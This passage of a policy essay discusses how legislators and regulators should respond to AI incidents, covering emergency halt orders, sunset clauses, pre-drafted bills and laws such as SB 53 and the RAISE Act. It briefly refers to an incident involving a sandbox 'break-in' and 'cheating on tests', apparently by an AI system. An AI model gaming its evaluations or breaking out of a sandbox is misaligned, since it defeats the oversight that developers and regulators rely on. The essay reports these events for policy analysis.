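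The hardest objection to answer is that regulators lack expertise. The American car-safety regulator had to borrow engineers from NASA during the Toyota crisis, and AI specialists are scarcer and better paid. In September 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced the first full-time hire for the state's AI office, about three months before the RAISE Act takes effect (Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They recommended hiring the way Britain's AI Security Institute does, which recruits technical staff quickly and pays them much more than other government bodies do.

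Regulators who borrow outside experts also take on their conflicts of interest. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting SB 53 into practice, one now works for Anthropic, one for OpenAI and one for California's Office of Emergency Services. An authority could sign contracts with outside laboratories before an incident and require their staff to declare such ties.

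### Stopping a system before anyone knows the cause

California's SB 53 gives no official the power to halt a model. Its predecessor, SB 1047, would have required developers to maintain a kill switch, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. New York Governor Kathy Hochul has since said that her state could require one. A kill switch makes a shutdown technically possible, but regulators also need the legal power to order it.

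That right is useful only if the authority can act on evidence of dangerous behaviour without first proving a defect, as California could when it suspended Cruise's permits. Where no suitable power exists, officials may improvise, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The European Commission can have a model restricted or recalled, but a recall does little about a research model that never leaves its developer's computers.

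Aviation law shows how to limit an emergency power. If the FAA suspends an airline's or pilot's certificate immediately, the holder has 48 hours to ask the NTSB whether there is really an emergency. The NTSB must answer within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60. A law on AI could adopt the same idea, with these limits:

- the order covers only the dangerous activity, such as internet access for test agents
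- it expires after 14 days unless the authority presents new evidence
- a judge or independent panel reviews it within five days
- the authority publishes its reasons, leaving out details that would help attackers

Keeping halt orders short limits the cost of mistakes. Suppose an authority halts ten AI systems on suspicion, and eight turn out to be safe. If each unnecessary halt lasts two weeks and costs $10 million, the mistakes cost $80 million. At the same rate, six-month halts would cost about $1 billion. If the two justified halts prevent $200 million of harm each, the power to halt systems is worth having with two-week orders but not with six-month ones.

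Time limits also have drawbacks. A reviewer who knows little about AI may approve every renewal, and an order may expire before investigators finish. A shutdown can erase evidence in a system's working memory, so the order should require the company to copy it first. Where hospitals or other essential services depend on the system, restricting some uses may be better than stopping them all.

### Drafts written in advance

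Policy windows close quickly, and a legislature without a draft ready may miss one. Bommasani and colleagues published their recommendations on 17 June 2025. Three weeks later, State Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 to include many of them, according to his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. In New York, Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the state's bill or replace it with California's law, and the compromise adopted much of California's wording, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

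The copied text included the definition of a critical safety incident. Illinois adopted that definition too, so all three states have the same gap. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws.

A draft can also reflect what its backers want. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 names three advocacy groups as the bill's source, including Encode, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by technology companies weakened the bill. After the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI may have sincerely changed its mind, but large developers can also bear new duties more easily than small rivals.

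Other drafts fit the last incident too closely. A law written only with the Hugging Face incident in mind might regulate sandboxes and ignore chatbots that harm their users. Before an incident, legislative staff could test a draft against different kinds of cases, such as a break-in, a suicide and a stolen model, and publish what the draft would have required in each. They could also leave technical details to an agency that can revise them.

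### Acting fast or waiting for findings

Investigations can take more than a year. NASA reported on Toyota's electronics more than 17 months after the San Diego crash, and the NTSB took 20 months to explain the crash in Tempe. By then, the public may have lost interest or another person may have died.

Acting at once risks fixing the wrong problem. Details of the warnings OpenAI's staff missed did not come out until weeks after the company admitted the break-in, so a law drafted in July 2026 might have covered cheating on tests but left out any duty to act on warnings.

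A law passed soon after an incident can include a sunset clause, which makes it expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The clause can win votes from legislators who doubt the evidence, and it gives the legislature a date to reconsider the law. But the decision to renew often depends more on politics than on findings. The Patriot Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the September 11 attacks, set 16 surveillance provisions to expire in 2005, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. Congress let the federal ban on assault weapons lapse in 2004. Companies may also put off expensive changes if they expect a rule to expire.

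After an incident, legislators can pass some measures before investigators establish the cause. Duties to preserve evidence, report incidents and warn victims make sense whatever the investigators find, so there is little reason to delay them. The case for requiring a particular sandbox design or training method depends on the cause. If such a requirement seems too urgent to wait for the official findings, the law could let it expire a year after they are published, which would give legislators time to read them before voting on whether to renew it.

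### Regulating before a disaster

Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to draw on modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies, as well as on harms that have already occurred. They argue that early choices matter because later technology and policy build on them. They take no position on any particular bill and acknowledge that experts disagree about how likely severe harms are.

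There is also a reasonable case against regulating harms that nobody has seen. Such rules may be badly aimed, and companies have to follow them anyway. Eight members of Congress urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, calling its concerns "hypothetical". Two of them, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local after the break-in that they did not regret their opposition. Khanna prefers federal regulation.

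Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, believes it would have covered the break-in. He may be right, because the bill required developers to report some incidents that raised the risk of catastrophe, even if no harm resulted. Reporting the break-in would not have prevented it, but the bill's annual outside audits might have found that staff were not passing on warnings.

Europe's AI Act shows how an early choice can become outdated. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The lead drafters of the code's safety chapter assumed this would cover five to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They recommended reviewing the code about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

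SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year, starting in January 2027, to the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers. Only the legislature can adopt these updates, and the requirement does not extend to the definition of a critical safety incident. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives that state's AI office more freedom, since the office can consider additional reporting requirements by regulation, so New York might be able to require reports of incidents like the Hugging Face break-in without passing another law.
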